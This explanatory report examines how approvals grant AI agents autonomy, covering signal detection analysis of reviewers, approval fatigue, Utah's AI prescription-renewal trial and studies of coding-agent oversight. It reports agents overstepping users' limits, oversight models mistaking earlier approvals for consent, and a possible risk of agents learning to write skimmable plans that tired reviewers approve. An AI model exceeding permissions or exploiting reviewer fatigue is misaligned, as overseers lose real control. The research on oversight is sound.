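# How telling reviewers that their approvals grant autonomy changes their oversight judgments

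## What does it mean for an approval to grant autonomy?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as issuing payments, editing files and sending messages, as well as producing text. Organisations that use agents often require a person to approve an action before it takes effect. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step. Some operators use *earned autonomy*, in which a system may act with less review after its record, often a record of approvals, meets a set standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several sources that favour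 graduated autonomy because approving every action already strains reviewers.

A *reviewer* is a person who approves, rejects or corrects an AI system's proposed or completed actions. In a shop whose AI agent proposes refunds, a reviewer might open a request for $60 for a parcel that never arrived, read the tracking record and approve it. That approval settles one refund. But if the screen also shows that this is approval 240 of 250, and that after 250 the agent will issue refunds without review, the reviewer might judge the same refund differently, even though the facts of the case haven't changed.

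The extra line is a *consequence notice*, a message or display telling reviewers what their approvals lead to. The figure of 250 is a *promotion threshold*, the number or rate of approvals at which the system gains autonomy. An expected-value model can suggest how reviewers ought to respond, but learning how they actually respond requires evidence, and their response may depend on how an approval affects cases beyond the one under review.

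### Four routes from an approval to autonomy

Sometimes a reviewer knowingly grants a standing permission. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks before it runs a command such as a project's test suite. Besides "Yes", the prompt can offer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing this for a command saves a rule that covers future sessions anywhere in the same code repository, whereas an approval for file edits lasts at most until the session ends. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, object that "always allow" clicks keep widening what an agent may do, with no principled mechanism for narrowing it again. A Claude Code user can delete a saved rule, but has to think to do it.

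Software can also add each approval to a count or a rate, with no change to the button the reviewer presses. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines the unmodified approval rate as the share of reviewed proposals that people approve without changes. Jarmak cites a practitioner, Priya C, who suggests roughly 95 per cent as a starting policy for widening an agent's authority, and adds that no measurement supports the cutoff. Over 250 refunds, 95 per cent would allow 12 rejections or corrections. A single rejection matters more under a 95 per cent rule, where it takes 19 clean approvals to offset, than under a count of 250 approvals, where it merely fails to move the agent forward. Both measures treat approval as a sign of trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue.

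Approvals can become training data. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train models on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. The listed data include "Outputs accepted or modified by you". The link to autonomy is less direct here, because training changes what a later model proposes but does not determine what anyone will permit it to do. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a more direct link. Its coding agent passes each approval or denial to a small statistical classifier, which learns when the agent must check in with the developer. In one example, five approvals on a utility file make the agent less likely to check in about that file in future sessions.

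An approval may also help end a trial phase, in which a manager or regulator looks back over a period of reviewed work and decides whether review should continue. Utah's scheme for prescription renewals by an AI system has such a phase. The effect of a single approval is then less certain, because someone still has to make the decision and may also consider complaints and error reports. The routes can also combine, as they do for the refund agent, whose trial ends when a count reaches its target.

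These routes differ in whether the reviewer can approve the case and withhold the autonomy. With "don't ask again" they can, because they can choose a plain yes instead. A Copilot user can opt out of training and still accept code. But when each approval counts toward a threshold for autonomy, the reviewer can keep the agent at 239 only by rejecting, or leaving unanswered, a refund they believe is sound.

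An agent's autonomy can also depend on its performance instead of on approvals. Under *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, an agent gains a level of autonomy when its scores on a set of tests meet a required standard, and drops back automatically when later evidence crosses a threshold. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, would let an agent gain authority through good performance, but only below a ceiling that the user sets at the outset and that only a new grant from the user could replace. An agent can also gain autonomy unintentionally, when reviewers approve its actions reflexively. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, would reject a bank's claim about how little autonomy its agent has if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance.

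### Looking less and demanding less

If the notice makes a reviewer approve more refunds, we cannot tell why from the number alone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates two possible reasons. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. *Discrimination* is how well a reviewer tells faulty cases from sound ones. The *approval standard*, or criterion, is how sure a reviewer must be that a case is sound before approving it. The *detection rate*, the share of faulty cases that the reviewer rejects, depends on both.

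The table uses invented figures for 100 refunds, 10 of them faulty.

| Reviewer | Faulty refunds rejected (of 10) | Sound refunds rejected (of 90) | Total approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 9 | 83 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Looks less | 4 | 5 | 91 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Demands less certainty | 6 | 3 | 91 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The reviewer who looks less approves about half of the refunds without reading them and checks the rest carefully. The reviewer who demands less certainty reads every refund but approves the doubtful ones. Both approve 91 refunds, which moves the agent equally far towards its autonomy threshold, but one has approved six faulty refunds and the other four.

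The last two columns come from standard formulas, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out for people checking AI-assisted work. Let H be the share of faulty cases rejected and F the share of sound cases rejected, and let z turn a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures discrimination. A higher c means that the reviewer needs stronger signs of a fault before rejecting, which is a laxer approval standard. (Studies that score acceptance instead of rejection reverse the sign. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c marks people inclined to accept the AI's advice.) A reviewer who checks less also has a higher c, because approving a refund unread means approving it without evidence. A rise in c could therefore reflect a laxer standard or less checking, and a fall in d′ is needed to show that the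 reviewer is checking less.

An operator can only fill in such a table if it knows which cases are faulty, and in a working queue it usually doesn't. One remedy is the *planted error*, a deliberately faulty case that the operator places in the queue to measure detection and blocks from taking effect. Hsu and colleagues propose habituation tests of this kind, and acknowledge that the tests need calibration, labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. Ten faulty cases is also a small sample, since one extra catch raises the detection rate by ten points.

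The approval standard can shift without a change in discrimination, as it did in one experiment. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence before saying yes than people who worked alone. Their criterion, c, was lower by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the version of the screen. Neither accuracy nor discrimination differed significantly between the groups. Reviewing refunds is a very different task, so the effect sizes may not carry over, but anyone who checked only accuracy in this experiment would have missed the change.

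### Automation bias

Reviewers are prone to *automation bias* with or without a notice. This is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what the automation missed. The refund reviewer shows the first form by approving a refund because the agent recommended approval. The reviewer shows the second when the agent fails to mention that the customer has already had a refund for this parcel, and the reviewer never opens the account history. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the idea to aviation research by Skitka and colleagues (1999), in which people followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was there.

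Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, distinguish automation bias from confirmation bias, the broader tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Each can strengthen the other. A reviewer who believes that the agent is nearly always right will search the tracking record for the line that confirms this belief. In the table's terms, automation bias can lead reviewers either to look less or to demand less certainty. It also sets the baseline from which a consequence notice would have to move them.

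### What a notice could change

A notice might lead reviewers to put in more effort. A reviewer who knows that approving a $60 refund also helps the agent qualify to issue later refunds unchecked might open the account history first. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they fitted their oversight of AI to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, so a message that raises the stakes could plausibly increase checking too. The effect might be greater if the notice also creates *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone else, such as having to explain after a fraud why one approved the refunds that got the agent promoted. More effort might not catch more faults, though. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors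 faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

The same line on the screen could just as easily lead reviewers to put in less effort. A reviewer who sees "240 of 250" knows that the agent already has 239 approvals and may relax, since colleagues have presumably checked its work. One more careful reading may also seem pointless if review is about to end anyway.

Reviewers could change their approval standard without changing how much effort they put in. A stricter reviewer asks for proof of non-delivery where the customer's word used to be enough, which blocks more faulty refunds but also more sound ones. A laxer reviewer gives the agent the benefit of the doubt, perhaps because they want the queue to go away or don't want to be the one holding things up at 240.

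The reviewer may also stop judging whether this customer should get $60 and start judging whether the agent should run alone. Someone who distrusts the agent may reject a sound refund to keep the count down, and someone who trusts it may approve a doubtful one. In the averages, this could look like a stricter or laxer standard, or like carelessness, since verdicts based on something other than the evidence in the case will also lower d′. The shift would be visible if the same refund got different verdicts at number 12 and number 240, or for two agents with different reputations.

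Several of these effects could occur together and cancel out. A reviewer who reads more closely and also demands less certainty might have the same detection rate as before.

### What stands in for a direct test

No published experiment appears to have compared how reviewers judge the same cases when they know that their approvals grant autonomy and when they do not. The nearest is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's actions, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0 per cent of the violating actions. With a screen that spelled out what the action would complete, given the agent's earlier steps, they approved 24.2 per cent. A plain chronological log of the same facts brought the figure to 32.5 per cent, so most of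 the drop came from having the facts at all. The adjusted gap between the log and the new screen was 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval that included zero. Approvals of harmless actions also fell, from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent.

Using the formulas above with the pooled rates, we find that d′ rises from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.8 with the new screen, and c falls from about 0.8 to 0.2. People told the cases apart better and also became stricter. But the new screen described a consequence of the action itself, for instance that an attachment contained data the user had said must stay private, and approving the action did not reduce later review.

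*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis in which people approved 40.3 per cent of the overreaching actions put to them under one permission arrangement and 66.8 per cent under another. The set-up around a prompt may therefore affect approvals a good deal, though neither arrangement involved a promotion threshold.

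The remaining evidence is by analogy. Some researchers have told people that their choices will train an AI, to see whether those choices change. This is almost exactly the training-data route, but the participants are mostly not looking for faults. Raters who know what a rating decides, and graders with an exam script just under the pass mark, do make judgments that have further consequences, but those consequences fall on a person, for whom they may feel sympathy. Research on progress towards a goal is relevant to the "240 of 250", and experiments on accountability are relevant to the fear of having to explain oneself later. Auditors and content moderators approve things for a living, under incentives that laboratories rarely reproduce, but a clean audit does not normally end the auditing.

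## How does a real scheme turn approvals into autonomy?

Since January 2026, an AI system made by the telehealth company Doctronic has handled patients' requests to renew prescriptions in Utah. In the first phase of the trial, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If the system's record in the trial is good enough, it will issue renewals itself, and physicians will review only a small sample of them.

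The law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can waive such rules for a limited time to test a product. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms of this test. The parties signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

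A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, and the patient answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. The system then recommends renewal or refers the case to a physician. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The approved list has about 190 common drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives.

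### Three phases and no pass mark

In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. They assess whether the decision is clinically appropriate, whether the system took an accurate history and whether it screened properly for drug interactions. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the system issues the renewal and a physician reviews it afterwards, too late to stop a mistaken prescription from going out. In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

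Taken literally, the 250 counts patients "processed through the system", not approvals, so the physician, unlike the refund reviewer, can't hold the count back by rejecting a renewal. A rejection instead lowers the physician concordance rate, the share of cases in which the physician and the AI agree. This is one of three benchmarks for phase one, along with the share of requests that the AI approves and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Doctronic must report its agreement rates to the state every month.

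The agreement sets no minimum for concordance. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that the system must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can start, but they gave no number either. A physician therefore can't know how much one disagreement will count.

Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, does have a pass mark. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs an agreement rate above 98 per cent on its first 250 requests and above 99 per cent on the next 1,000. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes both as conditions for moving to the next phase. The first mark allows at most four disagreements, since a fifth would lower the rate to exactly 98 per cent. A Legion reviewer who knows the rule,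 and knows that there have already been four disagreements, knows that one more would make the system miss its mark. That is much closer to the "240 of 250" message than anything in Doctronic's agreement.

### Conflicting accounts of the threshold

Published descriptions of the Doctronic trial differ on whether the threshold of 250 applies to patients or to each medication class. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford health-policy scholar Michelle Mello, gives the first 250 patients, as the agreement does. But a spokesperson for the state's Department of Commerce told MedPage Today, in a report that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted, that physicians must review "the first 250 prescriptions of each medication class". Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also describes a count for each class, and adds that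 once a class reaches 250, the system handles later renewals in it autonomously.

The drug list in the office's agreement has at least nine classes, from cardiovascular drugs to eye medicines. If those are the classes the spokesperson meant, physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last class left phase one, and they would approach a threshold nine times instead of once. Counting patients would also give a different total from counting prescriptions. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare for *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third medicine.

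Accounts of phase two differ as well. Under the agreement, physicians review every renewal for 1,000 patients. In August 2026 Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would instead sample 10 per cent of cases. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes a sample of about 10 per cent, starting as soon as a drug class passes its first 250 renewals. With one renewal per patient, a 10 per cent sample would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000. The terms may have changed, since the head of the AI office can amend the plan in writing, or the reports may have treated phases two and three as one.

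Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* tells patients that a physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal", which is true of the later phases but not of phase one. With so many different descriptions of the scheme, a reviewing physician could easily misunderstand what an approval leads to.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as confirmatory lab results. The AI escalated the remaining 28 per cent to a physician. Physicians thought 69 per cent of these escalations were appropriate and 31 per cent were overly cautious.

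Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 cases, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals and physicians would have questioned about 16. With 100 cases, they would have questioned six or seven.

When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of recommended renewals. The second physician therefore agreed with the AI on about 6 of the 9 recommendations in every 100 that the first had questioned.

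| Per 100 recommended renewals | Second physician approves | Second physician wants more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician approves | Not reported | Not reported | 91 |
| First physician wants more information | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The top row is empty because no account mentions anyone reviewing the approvals a second time. In its April letter, the state likewise promises further review only where the physician and the AI disagree. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

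We can roughly estimate the missing numbers by assuming that the two physicians are interchangeable, so that it makes no difference who sees a case first. Cases where the first physician approves and the second wants more should then be about as common as the reverse, which happened in 6 cases out of 100. Both physicians would approve 85 renewals, the first would approve 91, and at least one would approve 97. The agreement rate would range from 85 to 97 per cent depending on the counting rule, with no change in anyone's judgment. The assumption is shaky, though, because knowing that a colleague hesitated may change how a physician judges the case.

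State officials interpret the results as ordinary disagreement among doctors. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, they describe reviewers as agreeing with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". This may well be right. On the assumption above, two physicians would agree with each other on 88 recommendations in 100, which is close to 91. But measuring how often physicians agree with each other requires second opinions on approvals too, for instance on a random share of them.

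If knowing what was at stake made the first physicians more lenient, the extra mistakes would be among the 91 approvals, which nobody reviewed again. The published percentages also don't show which renewals were faulty, so readers can't use them to separate how well physicians recognized faulty renewals from how strict they were. A physician who asked for lab results may have spotted a real problem or just wanted more certainty than a colleague did.

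Both 91 and 97 per cent would fall short of Legion's first pass mark. This comparison is rough, because asking for more information is not the same as judging the AI wrong, and Legion's physicians may count such requests differently.

### Who the reviewers were and what they knew

The reviewers were physicians working for Doctronic, the company whose product stood to gain autonomy. Doctronic also supplies the monthly figures. There is no evidence that this swayed anyone's judgment, but it is an obvious reason for an outside check.

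Much less is public about what the reviewers knew. Under the agreement, the company's physicians will be "specifically trained in the program", a phrase that appears in a passage about cases that pharmacists send back for review. The agreement does not describe what the training covers, or whether reviewers see a running count of patients or their own agreement rate. They probably knew that a good record would lead to less review, because the phases are central to the trial and the agreement is public. But every reviewer could have known this, so there is no uninformed group to compare them with, and we cannot tell from the 91 per cent whether the knowledge changed their decisions.

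The agreement may also have affected how accountable the physicians felt. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain conduct rules against Doctronic's clinicians who rely on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and have no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and it is unclear whether the agreement protects a physician who actively reviews a case in phase one.

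A reviewer's verdict can change the system as well as its record. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians call escalations overly cautious. The state's AI office, however, welcomed overcaution in a new system and wrote of reducing it that "we aren't rushing to see that happen", according to its data sheet, which TechTarget quotes. After tuning, the system that gains autonomy may also differ slightly from the one physicians reviewed. Mello warned of a similar problem, in which vendors significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

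### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to recommend that it suspend the program immediately. Eleven of the 14 members signed. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and they argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision that requires someone to consider whether the dose still suits the patient, whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared and whether the medicine still works. Without that assessment, they wrote, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

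Officials replied the next day that they would not suspend the trial, because a physician was reviewing every refill decision. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could modify or cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks. This answers the board's concern well for phase one but less well overall, since the trial is meant to test whether renewals can go out without a physician reviewing each one. The American College of Physicians (2026) raised the same concern in June and urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

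The AI office gave the state's fuller defence in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May. It argued that covering clinicians often approve ordinary renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can already issue some refills from dispensing records alone. The office conceded that this was "not a complete defense", because a patient's recent test results matter most in long-term illness. The argument also raises a problem for the benchmark, since agreeing with physicians is not a very demanding test if they habitually approve refills after a quick look.

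The same memorandum proposed limits that would apply however good the AI's record became. The office wanted to drop flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. Patients taking certain blood thinners would need regular physician visits and would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill. A worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The office also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

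The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board voted unanimously on 21 May to ratify its letter. The board also voted to meet again with the AI office. By August, the board and the office had set up a joint working group, and the office had started an independent review of the data, which until then had come from Doctronic's physicians.

The early safety evidence was reassuring but limited. About three months into the trial, the office wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its physicians and the AI disagreed and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users.

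ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in July Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. In August the trial was still in phase one. The wider experiment has continued to grow. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by Legion, Nolla and the company August AI alongside Doctronic's, and reported that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Doctronic's original 12 months ended later that month, so its system could keep renewing prescriptions under the waiver only if the state granted the extension.

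## How do people approve AI agents' actions today?

The physicians in Utah review renewals for a system whose promotion depends partly on their verdicts, but most people who approve AI agents' actions are software developers working with a coding agent. The agent may ask for permission hundreds of times in a session, and a plain yes usually affects only the action in question. A consequence notice would have to work on people who have already formed habits under these conditions.

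People approve nearly all the actions that AI agents ask to take. Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This is just below the 95 per cent cutoff that Jarmak cites, though that cutoff counts only approvals without changes. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 7 in 100 requests deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 93 per cent, and if only 1 in 100 did, users would be refusing too many. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests deserved refusal.

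### Approval fatigue

Anthropic describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, a coding tool, write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the AI company Perplexity identifies the same weakness, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries. Anthropic and Cursor were both introducing features that let agents ask for approval less often, so they had a reason to stress how badly prompts work.

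*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about agents' permissions. About a third of the 107 said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so alike that "I stopped caring". Another described almost abandoning review when work was due in three hours. The researchers suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher, because people were reporting on their own diligence.

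Reviewers' attention fades more for some requests than for others, though. In the same survey, 76.6 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. Skimming the rest is a sensible use of limited attention, as long as reviewers can recognise dangerous requests at a glance.

People often let AI agents act without approving each action. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions go ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code. Because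 the study collected reports of trouble, its figures don't measure how often review fails. But they suggest that a notice urging people to look harder would achieve little when the prompt leaves out the information they need.

Saved permissions also cause problems. Claude Code's auto mode has a model check risky actions in place of the user. Switching it on drops any saved rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because many users had set such rules for convenience and the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the model. The model also misinterprets some past approvals. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

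### Do reviewers relax with experience?

Code review leaves a public record, whereas surveys depend on what people remember and admit. Developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, propose each change as a *pull request*, which other developers can approve, send back for changes or comment on. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

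| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Most reviews in both columns ended with only a comment, so the approval rates look low next to Claude Code's 93 per cent. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22 per cent.

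Comparing the first and last tenths makes the change look larger than it was for most of the period. Approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. It rose for 52 per cent of reviewers, fell for 28 per cent and didn't change for the rest. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues rather than slower reading.

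One possible explanation is that the later pull requests were easier. Their median size stayed about the same, which counts somewhat against this, although a short change can still be difficult. Another is that reviewers were becoming more lenient about all code, which would have raised the approval rate for human-written pull requests too. To check, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 37.8 per cent of the human ones. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1 per cent, about ten points below the agents' rate.

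This comparison uses monthly averages for a changing group of reviewers, because only 26 of the people reviewing agents' code had enough reviews in both periods for the researchers to follow them individually. The July rate for human code, 22.2 per cent, is based on only 207 reviews. Even without these weaknesses, the approval rates could have diverged because the agents' code improved during 2025 and the human code did not.

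### Habit or justified trust

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval rates. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code is usually fine. A growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval. Or they may have got into the habit of approving without much inspection. The researchers favour habit, mainly because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, with a rank correlation of −0.56. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before.

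The argument is weaker than it first appears. Comments can reflect faults found as well as effort spent, so better code would get fewer comments even from a reviewer who read every line. An approval also needs less explanation than a request for changes, so the two trends would be linked whatever caused them. And a reviewer with good reason to think an agent rarely errs is right to spend less time on each change. Yu and colleagues accept that some of the reduction in effort may be rational, but think it is too large for trust alone to explain.

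The study does not measure code quality. All four of the agents it compares received updates during 2025, and nobody knows how many faults their code contained at the start or the end. The careful refund reviewer in this report's first table, who rejects 80 per cent of faulty refunds and 10 per cent of sound ones, shows why this matters. If faulty refunds drop from 10 in 100 to 2 in 100, the reviewer's approvals rise from 83 to about 89 in 100, with no change in care or strictness. Planting errors or tracing bugs that surfaced after approval could help to separate habit from trust.

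Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that organisations watch for a falling rate of disagreement with an agent, since reviewers may be giving in, though the agent may also be improving. They add that a habit of approving could reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals from tired reviewers as successes and train on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans, which would encourage more such approvals. They present this as a risk, not an observed effect.

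Other evidence from GitHub seems to point the opposite way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that developers merged, or added to the project, had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to nearly 14 per cent, the usual figure for human-written code. Agarwal and colleagues say this conflicts with the habituation study, but both could be right. Their study measures whether anybody reviews a change, while the habituation study measures how a given person judges the changes they do review. The periods also barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end at about the time this decline begins.

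Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Earned autonomy would raise a similar question about whether a developer's approval of their own agent's work counts towards the agent's promotion.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Some users stop approving individual actions. In Claude Code, they can do this by turning on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. This resembles informal earned autonomy, in which users decide, without counting approvals, when the agent has done well enough.

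Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of its turns, a turn being the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops. More experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with new users checking each action before it happens and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still left about 91 turns in 100 uninterrupted.

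Part of the increase in interruptions would happen even if users were no more vigilant, because a user who approves each action can stop the agent by saying no at a prompt, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt it. Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a large sample that Anthropic had Claude sort by reason, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they had enough help to carry on alone in 7 per cent.

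The shift to auto-approval may have causes other than experience. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some new users may want to give it more independence from the start but find the setting only later. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually keen on the tool to begin with. Anthropic adds that software is easier to supervise than most work because people can test it before releasing it, and that the shift might be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Prescription renewals may be an example.

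There is some evidence that growing trust is justified, at least inside Anthropic. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Unlike the GitHub study, these data also measure quality, though Claude judged whether each task had succeeded.

### What people do when they can set standing rules

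These developers could grant autonomy, but nobody assigned them a way of doing it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* came closer to a controlled test. In its experiment, 113 people in the United States from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

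One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had selected beforehand which actions needed the user's approval, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first set four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could let the assistant go ahead, make it ask first or forbid that kind of action. Everyone saw the same descriptions of the actions.

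| Permission design | People | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the assistant asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 60% | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| Model decides when to ask | 44 | 54% | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| Standing rules | 35 | 40% | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

People with standing rules blocked the least. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Very little of this came from careless permissions, since a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, and only 15 went ahead automatically.

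This happened because the group rarely used its rules to allow or forbid actions in advance. Of the 140 rules its 35 people set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. When the assistant then asked, this group approved each of the seven overreaching actions more often than the other two groups did. Its approval rate for reading bank transactions was 65.2 per cent, against 35.3 per cent among people who decided on each action individually.

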